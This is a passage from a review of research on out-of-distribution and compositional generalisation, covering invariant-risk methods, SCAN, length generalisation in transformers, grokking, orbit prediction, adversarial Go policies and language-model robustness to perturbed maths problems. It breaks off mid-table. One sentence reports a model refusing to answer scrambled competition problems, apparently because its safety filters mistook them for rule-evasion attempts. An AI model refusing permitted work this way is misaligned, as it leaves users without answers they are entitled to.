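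Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed extrapolating the change in loss between training environments. The colour rule's error rises from 10% in one environment to 20% in the other, so another step of the same size gives 30%. The shape rule's error stays at 25%, which is now lower. V-REx, their simpler variant, adds the losses together and penalises their variance with weight β. If the losses are error rates, the total is 0.3 + 0.0025β for the colour rule and 0.5 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower total once β exceeds 80.

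IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, rejects colour for another reason. A classifier that relies on colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) writes the condition out in full, but it is hard to enforce exactly. The usual approximation, given in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022), minimises

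sum over environments of [Rₑ + α × (slope of Rₑ as one scales the model's outputs up or down)²]

If the slope is zero, making the model more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment.

Krueger and colleagues reported accuracy on the test digits of 17.1% for ordinary training, 22.3% for worst-group optimisation, 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for V-REx. They acknowledge that some of these results came from tuning on the test set.

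Each method can fail when its assumption is false. If one environment is inherently noisier, V-REx may make predictions worse in the others just to equalise the losses. IRM should not help if only the inputs change and the rule linking them to answers stays the same. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can nearly satisfy IRM's penalty by using the right features on almost all the training data while behaving like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. Those other inputs include almost all test data that are far enough from the training data. Worst-group optimisation is safest when every group appears in the training data, and in such cases it has substantially improved accuracy on rare groups.

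### When ordinary training caught up

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under equal conditions. The comparison used DomainBed, which combines seven datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain of a dataset and tested on the one left out, giving every method the same number of attempts to find good settings. The full comparison involved training 45,900 networks.

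Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and worst-group optimisation 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, reached 67.2%. It makes the statistics of a network's features match across domains. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that it did so because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

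Part of the problem was choosing the settings. On the coloured digits, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using held-back data from the training domains, and 70.2% when they used data from the test domain. Ordinary training rose from 52.0% to 58.5% with the same change. IRM could find a better rule, but nothing in the training domains indicated which settings would find it. They therefore argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, and that every such method rests on an assumption that nobody can test in advance.

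Later methods have not clearly overturned this result. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on four of the datasets and found it comparable to ordinary training. Research on IRM continues, and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method that uses auxiliary information to infer unlabelled environments. The bigger change has been in the training data. Data from the web already includes cartoons and sketches, so these are no longer new to a model when they are left out of the final stage of training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the study of domain generalisation "mostly came to a halt" once models trained on such data appeared.

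### Widening the distribution by hand

Engineers can also create variety through data augmentation, which means altering training pictures in ways that should not change the answer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used random crops, mirror images and colour changes, and turned one picture in ten grey. They describe augmentation as removing features. For example, if the colours of cows vary at random, colour no longer predicts the label, so the network is less likely to rely on it.

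Broadening the training data works if engineers guess correctly which features will mislead the network. Training on repainted photographs made a network rely more on shape, but training on one kind of visual noise did not help with another kind that looked similar.

Randomised simulation applies the idea to robots. Engineers train the robot's controller in many inaccurate simulators rather than one accurate one, changing the friction, object weight, lighting and motor delay between attempts. A controller that works across all these variations may also work in the real world, as it would in another variation. If friction in the simulator ranges from half to twice the expected value, a slightly slippery floor is inside the training distribution, but ice may not be. Engineers also cannot vary an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as a cable that catches on the robot's arm.

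### Is enough coverage as good as generalisation?

One position is that, once training data is broad enough, it stops mattering in practice whether a model is generalising or has seen similar data, because people who use a classifier want right answers either way. Missing coverage can also be easy to add. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would just collect some labelled ones, and the experiments with renditions suggest that a broadly trained model needs relatively few. The results on *LAION-C* also partly support this position, since the best models often beat people on distortions chosen to be new to web-trained models.

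The opposing view is that rare situations are too numerous to cover, and that no data exists yet for future ones. Suppose that 10,000 kinds of situation each occur once in a million cases. Together they make up 1% of all cases, but a training set of 100,000 examples has only about a 10% chance of containing any particular one. With 10 million examples, nearly all of them would appear, about ten times each. A hundred times as much data therefore solves this version of the problem, but there are usually even rarer situations. The logarithmic relation that Udandarao and colleagues found implies that steady improvement on those would require exponentially more data.

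No amount of past data covers a kind of device that nobody has built yet. Zhao proved that training data can't determine the right answers in a region they never reach, however large the dataset is. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* found that scale has also failed to remove some weaknesses on ordinary pictures.

Which position is right depends partly on how unfamiliar the new situations are. A future device may consist of familiar parts, and a model that can recombine what it knows needs data on the parts, not on every combination. The CLIP experiments give some evidence of this ability. Deleting nearly all drawings lowered the model's score far more than deleting the pictures closest to the test sketches, which lowered it by only about five points, perhaps because the model could still combine what it had learned from other drawings with what it knew about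 the objects from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this explanation in 2023 but left open whether a model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can recognise a sketch of a dog.

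## Can networks learn a rule well enough to apply it to new cases?

Recognising a sketch of a dog without having seen such a sketch before takes compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. This is hard to measure in models trained on web pictures, because nobody knows every combination in the training data. It is easier to measure with small artificial languages, because researchers write the grammar and choose which combinations to leave out of training.

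### New combinations of familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built such a language and called it SCAN. It has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with exactly one translation into a sequence of actions:

| Command | Translation |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

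They used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. Machine translation relied mostly on such networks in 2017. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants, and the best one overall had these scores on commands left out of training:

| Commands left out of training | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.7% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 13.8% |
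| Every combination that uses "turn left" | 90.0% |
| Every combination that uses "jump" | 0.08% |

In the first test, the network still got about 93% right when its training data included only 4% of the commands. In the last test, it could not translate "jump twice", even though its training data included "jump" on its own many times and every command for the other verbs, such as "walk twice". "Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". But the network still made mistakes. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

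Lake and Baroni accepted that networks might do badly on "jump" because nothing in the training data shows that it behaves like "walk". People assume that a new verb works like the old ones, but the network had no such prior. Lake and Baroni therefore added a few combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of these combinations, the network that had done best on "jump" got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should not need so many examples.

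The objection doesn't apply to the longer sequences, because the training data showed how every word combines with others. Stopping too early wasn't the network's main problem, since its accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6% when Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions.

### Practice at learning new languages

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", but they saw nothing in a network's design that would guarantee this. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, replied that a standard network can acquire this skill with practice.

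Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a stream of small invented languages. In each, four words stand for coloured circles and three for operations, such as "repeat the circle before this word three times". The network receives some translated phrases and has to translate a new one. The same words have different meanings in the next language, so the network has to learn how to work out meanings from the examples instead of memorising them. Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 such languages, then fixed its parameters and gave it a language with a new grammar.

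Lake and Baroni also taught that language to 25 people, using 14 examples. The people translated 80.7% of the new phrases correctly, and the network 82.4%. On phrases with longer translations than any in the examples, the people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as the people, partly because Lake and Baroni had put typical human mistakes into its training data at about the rate people made them.

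Meta-learning almost eliminated the problem with "jump", cutting the error rate to 0.22%, from 99.27% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. But the meta-trained network still failed on every command in SCAN's test of longer sequences, and on all three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar test with English sentences. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning helps when a new task resembles the practice tasks, but not otherwise. The network still depends on similarity to its training, though the similarity is now between languages instead of sentences.

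In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found a limit on the rules a network could learn from examples. The network had practised on languages in which every operation produced between two and eight circles. It could then learn "repeat five times", but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". A new network, trained on languages in which no operation produced four circles, could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had practised with three and five.

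Goodale and Mascarenhas also found gaps within the original test language. They tested the network on 100 random phrases, using every assignment of words to colours. It translated 51 correctly under all assignments and 25 under none. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% if the new colour was green and 16% if it was yellow. They did not test people on these phrases, but strongly suspect that people would do better. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of the task.

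Part of the dispute is about what Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why all human minds behave systematically, and never denied that a network could. A network that happens to get every phrase right doesn't explain why all minds do. This distinction matters for a theory of the mind, but much less for predicting whether a network will cope with a new case.

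### What it takes to add long numbers

SCAN's longer commands test length generalisation, the ability to correctly handle inputs longer than any in training. Most research on length generalisation uses arithmetic. Deep Learning with Python describes a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums, which becomes very accurate but never perfect. Chollet argues that it interpolates between its training sums and never learns the procedure taught in primary school.

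Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position information from earlier positions. The network runs through all its layers once for each new token in its answer.

Carrying makes addition difficult for such a network:

381 + 618 = 999

381 + 619 = 1,000

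Changing the last digit of one number in a sum by one can change every digit of the answer. In such cases, a network that writes from left to right must work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit. Random training sums rarely require this. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens one time in ten, so it passes through three given columns in a row one time in a thousand. A shortcut that looks only a few columns ahead is therefore right on nearly all random sums.

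The network must also find the two digits that belong to the same column. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers they are 11 tokens apart, and in a sum of two twenty-digit numbers they are 21 apart. Transformers usually keep track of order with position encodings, numbers that represent each token's place or its distance from other tokens. Training on short sums doesn't teach the network to use longer distances. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If attention depends only on distance and gives one distance more weight than any other, it can't solve tasks in which the required distance grows with the input.

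Fixed depth is another obstacle. Each layer works on all positions at once, so a network with 12 layers can perform only 12 steps in a row before it writes a token. The natural way to find a string's parity (whether it contains an odd number of ones) is to keep a running tally symbol by symbol, which takes as many steps as there are symbols.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, removed these obstacles by changing how they wrote the sums. They marked each column with a letter and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became

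a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9

The letters show which digits belong together. Because the answer now starts with the last digit, the network can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. In the ordinary format, networks did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. In the new format, most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits made no errors on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on these sums until Zhou and colleagues added more long carries to the training data. For parity, having the network write down the running tally helped, because each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers.

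Engineers can also change the network's design. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduced position encodings that line up the digits of each column. With these, networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) addresses the network's fixed depth by repeating the same layers as many times as the problem requires. These results suggest that Chollet's description fits the standard set-up because of particular features of that set-up, and not because networks use continuous functions.

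### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Standard transformers do extend some tasks to longer inputs without such help. Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven:

| Task | Extends to longer inputs? | What the next token depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | The last number written and the end point |
| Name the most frequent symbol | Yes | How often each symbol occurs |
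| Sort a list | Yes | The smallest number larger than the last one written |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | What followed the last copied symbol in the original |
| Copy a list with repeats | No | The exact place reached in the original |
| Add two numbers | No | Matching columns and a chain of carries |
| Find the parity | No | A tally over the whole string |

Networks trained on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers could count almost perfectly through sequences of 150 if the training sequences varied in length. When the training sequences were all the same length, the networks did not generalise to longer ones at all.

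Zhou and colleagues explained the pattern with a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. The language allows no loops or arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them. For copying without repeats, the program finds the last copied symbol in the original and writes the symbol after it. This fails when symbols repeat, because the last copied symbol may match several places in the original.

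Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem using a related language, C-RASP, whose programs mainly count symbols and compare the counts. They imagine an ideal learner that picks a nearly simplest transformer among those that fit every input up to length n/2 perfectly. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough n this learner is also right on all inputs up to length n. The theorem gives no threshold for n, and ordinary training only resembles the ideal learner.

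They also proved that some tasks fall outside the theorem's guarantee. One example is checking whether the second half of a text repeats the first. This requires every symbol of the first half, so doubling the text doubles the information that must pass between the halves. But in a network that uses positions only in the simple ways that carry over to any length, the information that can pass between them grows only with the logarithm of the length, so doubling the text adds just a fixed number of bits. The same argument applies to copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length.

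The theory predicts experiments well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple artificial languages, then tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks succeeded on the 13 languages for which a C-RASP program exists and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks trained on up to 200 symbols and tested on up to 500. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also describes C-RASP as highly predictive. However, these results concern small networks that learn one task from scratch and answer without intermediate steps.

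### Long chains of steps

Large language models had similar difficulties in 2023. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and it got 59% right. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every intermediate step.

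Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a problem to calculations in their training data. The partial calculations in the models' correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those in their wrong answers. The models also often got the first and last digits of a product right when the rest was wrong, because those digits depend on only a few digits of the input. When models wrote out their steps for multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one wrong step.

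They added a mathematical argument that long calculations are bound to fail. Suppose each step has a probability ε of going wrong, and that after a mistake each further step has a probability c of getting back to the right value. In the long run the chance of being right is at most

c ÷ (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is very small, because a wrong calculation rarely reaches the right value by accident. With ε = 1% and c = 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. But c may be much larger if the system can check its work. With c = 9%, the limit rises to 90%.

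The argument doesn't cover current models, which write long chains of reasoning, can go back to correct a step, and can use a computer program for arithmetic. Three-digit multiplication is now routine for them, and they write whole codebases, which requires far longer chains of correct decisions. The 2023 results still describe what the models of that time did when they worked straight through a calculation, but they did not reveal a permanent limit on transformer-based systems.

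### An exact rule that appears late

Dziri and colleagues also spent $50,000 training GPT-3 on multiplication long after its accuracy on familiar problems had stopped rising. They hoped for grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, but did not find it. Power and colleagues had reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers that learned tables of simple arithmetic. One network memorised its training examples within about a thousand steps but took nearly a million to do equally well on the rest of the table.

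Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. After 112 comes 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The table has 12,769 entries, and the network trained on 30% of them. By examining its parameters and internal activity, Nanda and colleagues found this method:

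1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle, using the sine and cosine of 2πk/113 times the number, where k is a whole number.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using rules from trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over several values of k.

For the right answer every cosine equals 1, so the total is as high as it can be. With a single k, some wrong answers would score almost as high. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 with k = 1 but −0.97 with k = 52, so using several values of k separates the right answer clearly from its neighbours.

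This mechanism developed more gradually than accuracy improved. It grew while accuracy on new sums was still poor, and accuracy jumped once the network had lost most of its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues had trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger parameters than using one rule for all of them, so the penalty gradually favoured the rule.

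This is good evidence against the idea that a chain of continuous functions can't hold an exact, step-by-step rule. Sines and cosines are continuous, and here they give the right whole number every time. Aguilar and colleagues had to supply the circle that made a repeating function easy to extend, whereas here the network learned one during training. But the result doesn't show that the network could generalise beyond its training distribution. The new sums came from the same table as the training sums, and every number from 0 to 112 appeared in training. By Chollet's 2019 definition this is still local generalisation, even though the network uses an exact rule.

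### Orbits without gravity

In Chollet's rocket example, people succeed because they worked out a general law of physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network learns such a law from planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

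They then examined whether the network had also picked up Newton's mechanics, in which a planet's future depends only on the current state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They used what they call an inductive bias probe, which reveals the assumptions a trained network brings to a new task:

1. They invented a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculated it for a small number of points on the orbits.
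2. They trained the network a little further to predict this quantity.
3. They recorded its predictions for other points.
4. They repeated this with 100 different quantities.

The network often made different predictions for points with similar states, which should not have happened if it relied on the state. It also often made similar predictions for points with very different states.

Next, they trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its star, which by Newton's law is

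F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A simpler model that received the true state as its input led the same program to Newton's law every time.

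One objection is that predicting an orbit doesn't require forces, since a planet's path is an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler found long before Newton. The network may simply have learned to continue ellipses, which was all its training rewarded. The comparison with the simpler model may also have been unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the simpler model may have received information that the recorded positions didn't contain. But missing information about mass wouldn't explain why distance was missing from three of the formulas.

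Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame two design choices. First, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was too distorted to give accurate distances. Second, they let the network look back over a long stretch of the orbit, which makes it easy to fit an ellipse.

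Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, added noise during training to keep errors from building up, and gave the network only the most recent positions. They report that this network formed internal representations of Newtonian forces, while a network given a long history of positions represented ellipses. Their test was easier because each orbit had a single planet and the strength of the star's gravity never changed.

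A transformer can therefore arrive at something like Newton's account if it is given the right prior. The prior here was that the next position depends only on the last few, a fact about mechanics that the researchers already knew. For a network without that help, the orbit experiment supports Chollet's view that a model can predict very accurately without learning a law that carries over to new problems.

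### A ring of stones

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. To look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The second program won more than 97% of its games with KataGo set to play well above the level of any human. It was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat.

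Its most effective strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A group survives only if it has enough free points next to it. One conjecture is that the network counts these points by passing information from stone to stone, which could count the same points twice when the stones form a loop. Such a rule would be right for nearly all the groups in the games KataGo played against itself during training. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs, and a strong amateur learned to use it without a computer's help.

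KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks also worked by capturing a ring.

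## Do language models fail when a familiar problem is slightly changed?

KataGo generated its own training games, so researchers had a fair idea of what its training data contained. They know much less about the training data of large language models, which includes a large part of the web. A model that solves a well-known maths problem may have worked out the answer, or the problem and its solution may have been in its training data, which researchers call test contamination. To check which is more likely, they change such problems slightly and measure how far accuracy falls.

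By 2026 the strongest models lost little accuracy when only the names or wording of a problem changed, while small models often lost a lot. Typing errors, misleading instructions and questions without an answer still caused mistakes even in strong models, although some of those mistakes were due more to the test than to the model.

### One problem and three variants

GSM8K is a popular collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. The table shows one of them, slightly shortened, and three ways to change it.

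| Version | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in total? | 72 |
| New name and object | Omar sells 48 hats in April and half as many in May. How many does he sell in total? | 72 |
| New numbers | Natalia sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May. How many does she sell in total? | 36 |
| Missing premise | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and fewer in May. How many does she sell in total? | Nobody can tell |

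A model that had memorised "72" could still answer Omar's version correctly if it recognised the problem despite the new wording, but it would get the other two variants wrong. Changes that preserve the answer therefore test whether a model depends on the wording, while changes that alter the answer test whether it can redo the reasoning.

Accuracy can also fall for simpler reasons. Replacing 48 with 4,836 makes the arithmetic harder without changing the logic. A typing error can change the problem itself. If it turns 48 into 84, the correct total becomes 126, but a model that answers 126 is marked wrong.

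The choice of score matters as well. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and calculates

largest fall = the maximum, over all kinds of change, of (original accuracy − accuracy after the change)

The changes include new names, a new setting, irrelevant facts, typing errors and an added premise that makes the problem unsolvable. A model's success on a problem counts as robust if no change lowers its success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and as spurious if any change lowers it by at least 25. This standard is strict because the worst of several results is more likely than their average to look bad by chance.

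### Early tests and a statistical dispute

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave language models familiar tasks with unfamiliar conventions. One task was addition in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 makes 82. The models of the time did much worse at this than at ordinary addition. In 2024, Nezhurina and colleagues tested leading models on versions of a riddle: if Alice has three brothers and four sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is five, since Alice is his sister too. The models often got it wrong, and their accuracy varied greatly with the numbers used, although the arithmetic was trivial.

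In the best-known test, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and produced 50 new versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. In a harder variant, adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

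The statistical objection concerns the 100 original problems. If a model can solve 80% of such problems, its score on a random hundred has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A model that scored 83% on the originals and 80% on the new versions may simply have been lucky the first time. The significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* treated the original score as exact, and by that test nearly every model's fall was significant. In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant by that test, but doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

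Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a better method, which compares each original problem with its own variants. They fitted

log-odds of a right answer = ease of the template + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If b is clearly below zero, the new versions really are harder for that model. They repeated the experiment on 20 of the original models, all with downloadable weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. The difference was statistically significant for only eight.

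Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what *GSM-Symbolic* had reported. After they controlled for the size of the numbers, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, did about equally well on old and new versions when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found was patterns learned from the training data.

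100 templates are too few to detect a small fall in performance, so a fall can be real without being statistically significant. But these results don't support a general conclusion about language models, and the models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

### Changing only the numbers

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried to keep the arithmetic easy. Their software changed the numbers in a problem in five steps:

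1. A language model wrote the solution as a formula, such as April sales + April sales ÷ 2.
2. The software checked that the formula gave the original answer.
3. The language model proposed new values that still made sense. The number of clips, for example, had to stay whole.
4. The software calculated the new answer from the same formula.
5. The language model listed every phrase that had to change, including phrases like "half as many", and the software replaced them.

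They began with 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had solved. Only 732 variants passed all the checks.

| Model | 2,000 original problems | 732 problems with new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% |

Barker and colleagues report falls of 12, 19 and 26 points. They measure these from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every source problem. This probably exaggerates the falls of the other two models, which had not solved them all, and even GPT-OSS might have failed some of the originals on a second attempt. The scores in the two columns aren't directly comparable either, since the 732 problems are a selection. The true falls probably lie between the two sets of figures. On two collections of shorter and more uniform problems, all three models solved at least 96.6% of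 the variants, so new numbers seem to cause errors mainly when the text is longer and more varied.

### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, but kept the numbers the same. It applied 13 transformations. These included spelling every word backwards, alternating the words of two different problems, and writing the text in a grid that runs down one column and up the next. The prompt explained how to undo nearly all of them, and the model had to recover the problem before solving it.

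GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Five open-weight models, most of them from 2025, lost an average of 54%. When the text was arranged in a grid with lines running alternately left and right, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the lines ran up and down, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3-30B about 1%.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. These refusals are a practical defect, but they reveal little about the model's mathematical ability.

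The open-weight models did worst when a transformation broke words into single characters. A familiar word is often a single token, but spelled backwards it becomes several unfamiliar ones. The models did much better on changes that kept words whole, such as putting "not not" in front of adjectives. The low scores therefore reflect difficulty reading the problem at least as much as difficulty solving it.

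Some models also ran out of space, because an answer longer than 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. When the text was arranged around a rectangle, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. These changes are also not slight from a person's point of view. Golikov and colleagues call them trivial to decode with pen and paper, but did not test any people.

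A separate experiment left the problems unchanged but put several unrelated ones into the same prompt. All five open-weight models became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew, while the closed models held up better. In the open-weight models examined internally, 10 to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems.

### Typing errors and rewording

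*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied gentler changes to eight standard tests. It covered GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows the average drop in score, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice tests under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
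|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra symbols before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Typing errors lowered every model's score by a similar amount, while paraphrases hardly affected any model except GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform with more. In a separate test, step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A single small change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

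Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all ten wordings and another under only five. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. The model is right 75% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and two thirds of it comes from the wording. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the share was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial models. But they ran each version only once, so these shares include variation that repeating the same prompt would also have produced.

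Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest drops in accuracy for a strong model in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They introduced typos into one word in ten, either by swapping two neighbouring characters or by hitting an adjacent key. On 100 GSM8K problems, swapped characters lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 97% to 82% with reasoning switched off, and from 96% to 73% with reasoning switched on. They take this as evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable to typos, but with so few problems, the difference between 82% and 73% could be due to chance.

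Zhu and colleagues trace the errors to the way a misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, which then attract too much of the model's attention. Inserting filler such as "um" leaves the other words whole and barely reduced accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on GSM8K with clean text, 84.0% with filler and 56.9% with swapped characters.

On maths problems, however, typing errors in numbers did the most damage. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, an altered number still looks like a number, and no reader could recover the original from the text. Part of the fall in performance must therefore come from marking answers to altered problems against the official answers to the original ones.

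*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) avoided this by keeping only variants that preserved the quantities. The study used the 100 problems on which *GSM-Symbolic* is based, 4,473 variants and four models from 2024 and 2025. The scores below give more weight to the most heavily altered variants.

| Version | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
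|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged problems | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
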